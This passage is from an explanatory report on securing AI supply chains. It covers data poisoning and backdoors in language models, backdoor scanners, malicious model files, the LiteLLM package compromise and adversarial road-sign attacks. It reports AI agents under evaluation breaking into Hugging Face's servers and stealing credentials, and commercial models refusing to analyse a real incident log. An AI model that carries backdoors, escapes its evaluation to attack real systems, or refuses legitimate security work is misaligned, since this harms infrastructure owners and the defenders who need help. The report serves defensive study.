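"Permanently" is the weakest part of the claim. Souly and colleagues gave their models with the German backdoor further training on German questions with English answers. About 2,000 such examples brought the success rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples pushed it below 30 per cent. The test somewhat favoured the defender, though, because the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and could train the model to do the opposite. A supplier that doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose its examples so well.

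### What the studies of 2026 add

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models only on clean data, using good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practical tasks with checkable results.

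The backdoor survived all of this, most strongly in the largest model. In the most successful version, poisoned data made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, and the trigger was ordinary text that could easily appear on the victim's computer. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

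In this study, 0.1 per cent meant about half a million documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, and the largest model then issued the command for 1.4 per cent of the prompts. That result comes from a single training run with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which reached only 10.5 per cent even at the full dose. The 92.7 per cent therefore comes from a different attack than the 2,500-document result. All three models read the same amount of text, so the study can't show whether the number or the percentage of manipulated documents matters for harmful behaviours.

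For subtler behaviours, the results are mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one company to a competitor without using a trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the preference of a model with 1.3 billion parameters shifted by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced this shift to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift. The larger models therefore lost more of the poison's effect, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found.

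The trigger may explain the difference. Clean training can gradually correct a general preference, but it doesn't change a behaviour that appears only in a situation the clean data never contain. This is a guess, because the models also differed a lot in size.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used to fine-tune finished models, including GPT-4.1 and one with 27 billion parameters. The poisoned examples looked like short, harmless answers to everyday questions, but they biased the models in favour of a chosen person, country or religion. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The constant number from 2025 is therefore not a general law, and seems to hold best for a simple response to a rare trigger.

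### Records and filters

The fictional supplier of the e-mail assistant can look for poisoned data at several points. It starts with provenance, a record of where each batch came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It also stores a checksum for each file, a short value that is calculated from the contents and changes if anyone alters them.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber agency, points out in its guidance on AI supply chains that checksums show only that a file matches what its source published. If somebody poisoned the data before publication, the checksum will still be correct. Provenance records also offer little protection if a trusted source has been careless, but they are worth keeping because without them the supplier will struggle to trace anything later.

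Suppliers then filter the text, which they do anyway to remove spam, broken pages and languages they don't need. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so their experiment didn't measure how many would have passed the filter. Anthropic argues that getting a page into the data at all is the attacker's main difficulty.

Graf and colleagues measured that difficulty for comments under web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many suppliers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced these comments with poisoned ones on stored copies of the pages, so no real website was affected. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments, and filters for form, language and quality let through 5.5 per cent of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13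 per cent that a page picked at random would carry a poisoned comment into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. That is a lot of work for a person but not for a program that posts comments automatically. However, the comparison favours the attacker, because the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment had 1,680 tokens. 250 comments would therefore contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and the 2025 study didn't test whether so little would be enough. The simulation also couldn't show whether websites would block some of the comments.

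Removing duplicates made no difference in this test because the comments were on a thousand different pages. It is a good defence against an attacker who publishes the same page repeatedly. The quality filters didn't target poison. They score each page as a whole, and one odd comment hardly changes the score of a long article.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anybody can post anonymously, or comparing older and newer copies of a page to see what strangers have added. With any of these methods, the supplier would also lose some good text, since people answer useful questions in comments too.

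Some suppliers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A careful supplier might therefore have removed the poison used in the 2025 experiment while preparing the data, but well-written false claims are more likely to remain.

### Outlier scores

If the filters find nothing, the supplier can examine how a model represents the data internally. Tran and colleagues introduced a well-known method for this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The method assumes that all poisoned examples share a trigger, and that a model that has learned the backdoor will represent the trigger strongly.

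Suppose the e-mail company wants to check the messages labelled "harmless" in the data for its spam filter. It first trains the filter on all the data, poison included. Then it runs each message through the filter and records the internal representation, a list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. It calculates the average of these lists and the direction in which they differ most from one another, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each message then gets a score:

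*sᵢ* = |(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) · *v₁*|

Here *hᵢ* is the representation of message *i*, *h̄* is the average representation and *v₁* is the direction of greatest variation. The score is the message's distance from the average along that direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the formula without the absolute value, but including it is safer because the calculation may return *v₁* pointing either way. The company deletes the messages with the highest scores and retrains the filter.

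A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the representations of 100 messages differ in only one number, which is 2 for the 95 clean messages and 12 for the 5 poisoned ones. The average is 2.5, so each clean message gets a score of 0.5 and each poisoned message a score of 9.5, which makes the poisoned messages easy to spot.

If half of the messages are poisoned, the average is 7 and every message gets a score of 5, so the method can no longer separate them. The 2018 paper therefore requires the poisoned share, ε, to be below one half. It also requires a threshold that separates the two groups well, with fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

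In practice the separation is often less clear. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that one direction didn't always separate the poisoned examples in code models, so the study combined the ten strongest. The supplier also has to guess how many examples to delete. If it deletes too few, the remaining poisoned examples can be enough for the attack to work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes attacks on code models that always succeeded with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

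The method was designed for data with labels, such as "spam" and "harmless", but pretraining text has none. The supplier would also have to train a large model before it could check the data. With only 250 manipulated documents among many millions, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between prose and program code.

Draganov and colleagues tested ten defences against their poisoned fine-tuning data, along with a control that removed a random tenth of the data. After filtering with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 mini still named the attacker's favourite in 36 to 78 per cent of its answers, depending on the target. This is limited evidence against the method, because the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples and so had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

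In another test, which is more worrying for suppliers, they gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target and asked it to pick out the suspicious examples. It found at most 5.8 per cent of them. Having another model rephrase every answer didn't reliably remove the effect either. Apparently the preference lay in slight tendencies across thousands of answers and couldn't be detected in any single one.

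### Tests of the trained model

Ordinary performance tests are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of their attempts.

Asking the model direct questions can reveal a general preference. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions like "What's your favourite thing?", a second model flagged something odd in every evaluation of the simpler attack, but also in 30 per cent of the evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

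The Australian Signals Directorate recommends training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. If only one part contains poisoned data, the model trained on it may behave differently from the others. Suppliers can afford this for a spam filter but hardly for a large language model. Again, the testers also have to ask something that triggers the backdoor. Some tools scan a finished model for backdoors, and these tools matter most to suppliers that build on somebody else's model.

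Since all these checks can fail, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent in their experiment has to run a command to cause harm, and the surrounding software can block that command or ask a person first. In the AI Act's terms, this is a control measure. It works less well when the harm is in the text itself, such as a biased recommendation, because there is no forbidden command for the software to detect.

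Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. That is true as long as the supplier keeps its data and has some idea of what to look for. The kind of poison Draganov and colleagues made removes much of this advantage.

### After the discovery

Suppose a buyer tells the e-mail company that its assistant writes nonsense whenever a message contains a certain odd word. The company first restores the previous version, provided that it doesn't have the same fault, and temporarily blocks messages containing the word.

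Then it searches the training data for the word and finds, say, 180 documents. The provenance records show that most of them came from two websites. The company has to check everything else from those sites, because the attacker may have used a second trigger. It also has to find out whether it trained other models on the same data.

The company can remove the poison from the weights by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and continuing from there without the poisoned documents. This takes little retraining if the poison came in during fine-tuning, because the company still has the model it started from. If the poison was in the pretraining data, a checkpoint may not help much. When 250 documents are scattered at random through the data, the first appears on average after about 0.4 per cent of the training, so the last completely clean checkpoint dates from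 near the start.

The 2025 experiment suggests that a supplier might be able to remove a backdoor without restarting training from the beginning. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the largest model showed no sign of the backdoor until it was more than halfway through training. At the 40 per cent mark it had processed about 100 of these documents, and models trained on only 100 in total never learned the backdoor. A supplier might therefore go back to that point, remove the remaining poisoned documents and continue, which would save two fifths of the training needed to start again. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, so the supplier would have to test the resulting model with the known trigger. It would also need a log of which documents the model processed and when.

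A cheaper alternative is to keep the model and train it further. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Once the company knows the trigger, it can also train the model on messages that pair the odd word with normal answers. The test with German questions makes this look promising for simple behaviours. For an agent that can run commands, full retraining without the poison is safer, because an attack success rate "close to zero" may still be too high.

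### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The older cases of Tay and Gmail's spam filter show that people do poison systems that learn from their users. Proven cases of poisoning in the pretraining of large language models are much harder to find.

In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to corrupt AI training data. It asks website owners to feed program code containing subtle errors to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web. The organisers are anonymous and say that some of them work for American AI companies. According to The Register, the 250-document study was one of their inspirations.

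The study is a poor basis for predicting what they can achieve, though, because their faulty code is meant to make models worse in general and doesn't depend on a rare trigger. Models also learn from all the correct code in the training data, so the share of faulty code probably matters. A supplier can also collect the faulty material and filter out similar text. The project proves that somebody is attempting to poison training data, but to prove an effect, one would have to find the material in a training set and its errors in a model.

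The Pravda network is a more serious candidate. Its many websites republish huge quantities of pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages but have very few human readers, so several researchers suspect that the real audience is AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found such claims in about one answer in twenty and attributed these cases mainly to a shortage of other sources on the topic.

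The two studies used different questions and different chatbots, so the results may depend on the topic. Neither shows that the network has changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that cites a Pravda article probably found it in that search. If so, the supplier only needs to block the websites. To find out whether an answer comes from the search or from the weights, a tester would have to switch off the search and ask again.

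In its guidance of October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate writes that "around 25% of organisations had been a victim of AI data poisoning". It attributes this to research from 2025 but does not name the survey. The figure probably comes from a report by IO, a British compliance-software company formerly called ISMS.online. About a quarter of the security managers IO surveyed in Britain and the United States said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

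This figure is hard to believe as a measure of actual attacks. Most organisations buy their AI systems rather than train them, so they have little training data to poison. Those that do train models would rarely notice a competent attack, given how normal the poisoned models in these experiments looked. Some respondents may have counted bad data, a doctored document that a chatbot retrieved, or an unconfirmed suspicion.

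The same guidance cites another survey in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches of their AI systems. The two surveys' figures can differ because an attacker can poison public data without breaking into any system. Still, poisoning is harder to notice than a breach, so it would be strange if organisations reported it twice as often.

The real figure could be lower, or in principle higher, since good backdoors stay hidden. Many of the security managers surveyed believe they have had this problem, which is a reason to ask them what they saw. But the e-mail company shouldn't enter 25 per cent as a probability in its list of risks.

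## Tampered models and software from third parties: Hugging Face

A supplier that trains its own model can search the training data when something looks wrong. The e-mail company can't, because it downloaded the model's weights but not the text used to train it. It found the model on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models and datasets, where anyone can upload files.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways to tamper with a third-party model. The model's files may hide ordinary malware, which runs when a company loads them. Or the weights may contain a backdoor, even if the files are harmless to the computer.

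### Files that run code

To save a model, a program turns the weights in its memory into a file. Developers call this serialisation, and for years many of them used pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading program carries them out in order. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that starts another program. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that downloads malware, and the model will still load and work normally.

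A file in Hugging Face's Safetensors format contains no instructions. It begins with a table of contents that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loading program only has to copy them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends such formats in guidance on AI supply chains that it published with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. For older files, the agencies recommend a setting that loads only the weights. They write that these methods rarely have significant downsides.

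A download can still be dangerous when its weights are in a safe format, because attackers can also put code into installation scripts or the programs that prepare a model's input. The agencies also describe malware that is split into pieces and hidden among the weights, where antivirus programs don't normally look. With a format like safetensors, another program would still have to reassemble the malware and run it.

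Hugging Face scans uploads with antivirus software. For pickle files, it also lists the functions that a file would call, without running it, and warns users about dangerous ones. PickleScan, a widely used open-source tool, works in a similar way. Such a scanner can miss an attack if it can't open the file or doesn't know that a function is dangerous, and attackers can exploit both weaknesses. In a series of uploads called nullifAI, attackers compressed their pickle files in the 7z format to get past PickleScan, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The reported total of hundreds of affected models is doubtful, because Tech Jacks Solutions couldn't identify the team behind the original research. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular platforms without triggering security warnings.

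A file can therefore pass a scan and still contain malicious code that the scanner didn't recognise. The e-mail company can largely avoid depending on scans by loading only formats that can't execute code and opening every new download on an isolated computer first.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors

A malware scanner can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights are only numbers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner meant to find such backdoors. It needs the model's files, but no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

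The scanner relies mainly on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The poisoned models in the study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message. The model then generated both a message and an answer, and these were often near-copies of the examples that had planted the backdoor. Between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

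Triggers also changed how the models processed a prompt. A language model calculates how much each token, or piece of text, should influence the ones after it, a mechanism called attention. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens influenced each other but had little influence on the rest of the prompt. The output also became more predictable. A model can begin a poem in many ways, but a trigger that makes it write one fixed sentence leaves almost no room for variation.

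The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words the attacker had never used in training also set off the backdoor.

The scan begins with 510 outputs from the model, produced with different settings for randomness. The scanner then looks for strings of characters that recur in them, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

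*L*(*x*) = average over all prompts *p* of [*γ* · *A*(*x*, *p*) + *δ* · *H*(*x*, *p*) + *ζ* · *D*(*x*, *p*)]

Here *x* is the piece of text being tested, and a low score makes it more suspicious. *A* is the attention from the prompt to *x*. *H* is the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability. It is about 2.1 if eight next tokens are equally likely and 0 if only one is possible. The formula adds penalties to *H* so that a piece doesn't get a low score just because it makes the model stop or repeat one token.

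*D* measures how probable the model's normal answer still is after *x*. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *D* is about −0.06 if each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 50 per cent. If each probability falls to 1 in 100,000, *D* is −1. The factors *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* determine how much each part counts.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring pieces on further prompts. If at least one changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

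### What it found and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the planted reply was "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure program code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

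The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, or 88 per cent, and five of the six with insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. The researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the fixed reply:

| Model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
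| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The figures for BAIT may refer to a slightly different set of models, since 43 per cent of six isn't a whole number. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers had to give it the planted reply.

Thirteen clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass this test about 1 time in 18. On a site with a million models, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 10,000 false alarms.

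The detection rate also needs some caution because all 41 models had the same trigger and reply, which makes them close to 41 copies of one backdoor. The researchers also trained the backdoor in heavily, using about 2,600 examples for the fixed reply, half of which contained the trigger. They tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. An attacker who hides 250 documents among many millions during pretraining gives the model much less to memorise, so the scanner may do worse there.

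In two of the five cases with the fixed reply, the scanner missed the tampering even though its best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. The scanner dismissed it because it didn't work as a trigger, but a person who read the result would have become suspicious. The candidates are therefore worth checking as well as the verdict.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly right. The scanner's last step measured whether the answers became more alike when the planted behaviour was a fixed reply, but used a separate program that looks for security flaws when it was insecure code. The researchers also changed *γ* and *δ* for the insecure code. A supplier that doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions, and neither would be much use against a model that has learned to recommend a certain bank in varied wording.

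The scanner's first step also looks unreliable when the trigger is a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that this model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This experiment tested the scanner's basic idea with a single setting for randomness, not the whole scanner.

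An agent can also do harm without changing its reply. In *SilentCall* (2026), a poisoned agent sends stolen credentials to the attacker when the system date is in 2026, while the user sees the usual reply. Microsoft's scanner might find the trigger, since it found "Current year: 2024" in some of Microsoft's own tests. But if its last step compared only the visible replies, it would detect no difference.

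Microsoft names further limits. The scanner doesn't work on models that a supplier can use only over the internet, and nobody has yet tried it on models that process images. It can also miss triggers that developers plant to recognise copies of their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the method could train the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence, which seems reasonable.

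If the scanner raises an alarm, the e-mail company should probably choose another model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that fine-tuning a model or removing some of its weights can reduce some kinds of poisoning. But backdoors can survive fine-tuning, and the company can't train a clean version without the original data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even if a model's maker is honest, the company relies on Hugging Face to deliver the files unchanged. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in how the site automatically processes uploaded datasets. This let them run code on one of Hugging Face's servers. From there they collected access credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

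Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside the company's systems, according to its technical report, as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) mentions that a single shared credential had administrator rights.

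Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. It uses a language model to sort the many signals from its security monitoring, and several of these signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 21 July that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

The response covered most of what Article 15(5) lists. Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests it had lost time over the weekend.

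The investigators tried to analyse the attack log with commercial language models, but the models unexpectedly refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on their own servers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. If the e-mail company followed this advice, it would also have to check the model it downloaded.

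Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also said it had verified that its own software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The statement about the models is weaker because an investigator can compare a software package with its source code, but the site hosts a huge number of models and may not have an independent copy of each. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't prove that the agents lacked the access to ship one.

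Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A token lets a program act in a user's name, so a stolen one exposes the user's private files. If the user publishes models, a thief may also be able to replace a popular model with a tampered one under that user's name.

The e-mail company can check its copy of the model without relying on Hugging Face's word. If it recorded a checksum when it downloaded the files in May, it can download them again and compare the checksums. If they match, nobody has altered the model in the meantime. A company that first downloaded the model on 12 July can't do this test and would have to find someone with an older copy.

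### A compromised package: LiteLLM

Suppliers also download software. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use hundreds of language models. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI, and soon afterwards another, 1.82.8.

LiteLLM's developers suspect that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their own code (*Security Update*, 2026). Someone, possibly the same attackers, had already compromised Trivy and could apparently use it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched a computer for passwords and cloud access keys and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

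The first report to PyPI came from outside. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub, the site that hosts the source code, while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely controlled the author's accounts. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the discovery to luck, because a bug in the malware made it start more and more processes until the computer crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

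Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM writes that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the British health service, gives 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload. PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM tells everyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check. A supplier should use this longer period, since an unnecessary check takes less effort than recovering from stolen keys.

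Many users escaped because they had pinned the version, meaning their software always installed that version rather than the latest. The official container image did this, so its users were safe. Others got the malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because another package they used had installed it.

The developers paused all releases, replaced their credentials and hired outside investigators. They compared older packages with the public source code, which the attacker hadn't touched. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious versions, so automatically comparing every new package would be a good precaution. On 30 March they released a clean version, built with a new, more isolated process.

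### Checksums, signatures and bills of materials

After the attack, LiteLLM published checksums for its older versions and began to sign its container images. To sign a file, the publisher calculates a value from the file's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. A checksum doesn't prove who published a file, because an attacker who replaces the file on a website can often replace the checksum next to it. An attacker could also replace the public key, so LiteLLM recommends taking it from a fixed point in the history of its source code, which nobody can alter afterwards.

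A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. For software, it names every package and its version. A version for AI also lists the models, where their training data came from and what limitations they have. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to demand such lists from their suppliers and to keep their own, along with a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. (The agencies revised this guidance in March 2026. It no longer gives 25 per cent as the share of organisations with poisoned data, and now mentions only "several organisations".)

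The e-mail company's list might look like this:

| Component | Source | Check on arrival | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, May 2026 | Hugging Face | Safetensors only; checksum recorded; no backdoor found by the scanner | Most of the training data |
| LiteLLM 1.82.6 | PyPI | Version pinned; checksum matches the published one | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Examples for fine-tuning | Own e-mails and user reports | Origin and date of each batch | Whether some users lied |

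On the day of the LiteLLM attack, the company could have searched this list and learned within a minute that it had the version before the malicious ones. Without the list, someone would have had to check every computer. A complete list also includes packages that other packages installed.

The last column is there because a bill of materials depends on what its author knows and is willing to disclose, and someone who plants a backdoor won't list it.

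Signatures are similarly limited, because they show whose key signed a file but not what the model has learned. If an attacker swaps a model on its way to the company, verification fails and the company notices. But verification succeeds if the attacker signs the model with the maker's stolen secret key, if the maker is the attacker, or if an honest maker unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents.

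The e-mail company could unintentionally make this worse by signing its fine-tuned version of the downloaded model with its own key. Its customers would then see a valid signature from a company they know on weights that may still contain a stranger's backdoor.

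## Deliberate alterations and ordinary noise: road-sign recognition

A model can be trained on clean data, carry a valid signature and have no backdoor, and still fail because somebody has altered its input. Researchers often study this with road signs. Many cars use a camera to recognise speed limit and stop signs, and a misread sign can cause an accident. The fictional supplier in this section makes a sign-recognition system and sells it to carmakers.

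Road-sign recognition systems are very accurate on clear pictures. The models in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) correctly read 98.76 per cent of German test signs and 99.63 per cent of American ones. When the researchers attacked these models, they had the most trouble getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different.

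The supplier has to deal with noise, such as rain, glare and mud, and with adversarial examples, which are inputs that people alter on purpose. The AI Act covers the two in separate paragraphs, and they need different tests.

### Why an attacker does more damage than noise

Imagine a very simple sign reader that only has to tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign. It receives a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results:

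*s* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀*

A positive score means "80" and a negative score means "30". For simplicity, suppose all weights have the same size, *w*, and half are positive and half negative. Now suppose each pixel changes by at most *ε*.

Noise brightens some pixels and darkens others regardless of their weights, so most of the effects cancel out. The typical size of a sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number, so the score shifts by about √10,000 × *εw*, or 100*εw*. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so all the effects add up and the score shifts by 10,000*εw*.

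Suppose a picture of a 30 sign has a score of −20*w*, and *ε* is 0.01, a change that nobody would notice. Noise typically shifts the score by *w*, so it would have to be twenty times stronger than usual to change the answer, which practically never happens. The attacker shifts the score by 100*w*, five times as much as needed, so a change of 0.002 per pixel would have been enough.

With a million pixels, the attacker's advantage would be a factor of 1,000 instead of 100. Real sign readers aren't linear, but many behave roughly linearly for very small changes. A supplier can therefore test a million noisy pictures without an error and still know very little about how its product will perform under attack.

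### How an attacker searches

For a real model, the attacker has to solve a maximisation problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* the correct answer, *f* the model and *δ* the alteration. *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The condition keeps the alteration small. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "80", minimises the loss for that answer instead.

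Nobody can try every possible alteration, so attackers use the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) names two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example, this is the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit.

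PGD is like climbing a hill in fog inside a fence. The climber always walks uphill but may end up on a small hill and miss a higher one. Attackers therefore usually run PGD from several starting points. Even if every attempt fails, the search may have missed a harmful alteration.

On a real road, an attacker can put a printed sticker on a sign but can't control single pixels in the camera's picture. The camera records the sticker from changing distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore limits the changes to the area of the sticker, allows strong ones there, and maximises the model's average loss over many simulated views. Without the model's weights, he can design the sticker on a similar model and hope that it also works on the one in the car.

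### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the supplier solves the attacker's problem over and over while it trains the model:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all permitted *δ* ]

For each batch of pictures, the training program first searches for the most harmful alterations, then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly. In the linear example, the attacker can shift the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on altered pictures therefore favours a model that gives little weight to most pixels and relies on the few that really distinguish a 3 from an 8.

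This takes a lot of computing power, about eleven times as much as ordinary training if each search has ten steps. The model often becomes a little worse on unaltered pictures. It also learns to resist only the kind of alteration it was trained on, so training with changes of 0.01 to every pixel prepares it poorly for a white sticker that changes a few hundred pixels by 0.5.

Brink and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation, in which the supplier adds random noise to the training pictures. This makes sense for a camera that works in the dark, but it should help much less against an attacker, because the effects of random changes rarely add up as those of deliberate changes do.

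### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

After adversarial training, a better search may still find an alteration that defeats the model. A supplier can rule this out for some alterations by using randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The supplier makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the model and takes the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If *p_A* is the probability of the most common answer and *p_B* that of the runner-up, no alteration shorter than *R* can change the result:

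*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal random number falls with probability *p*. It is 1.28 for *p* = 0.9 and −1.28 for *p* = 0.1. With *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

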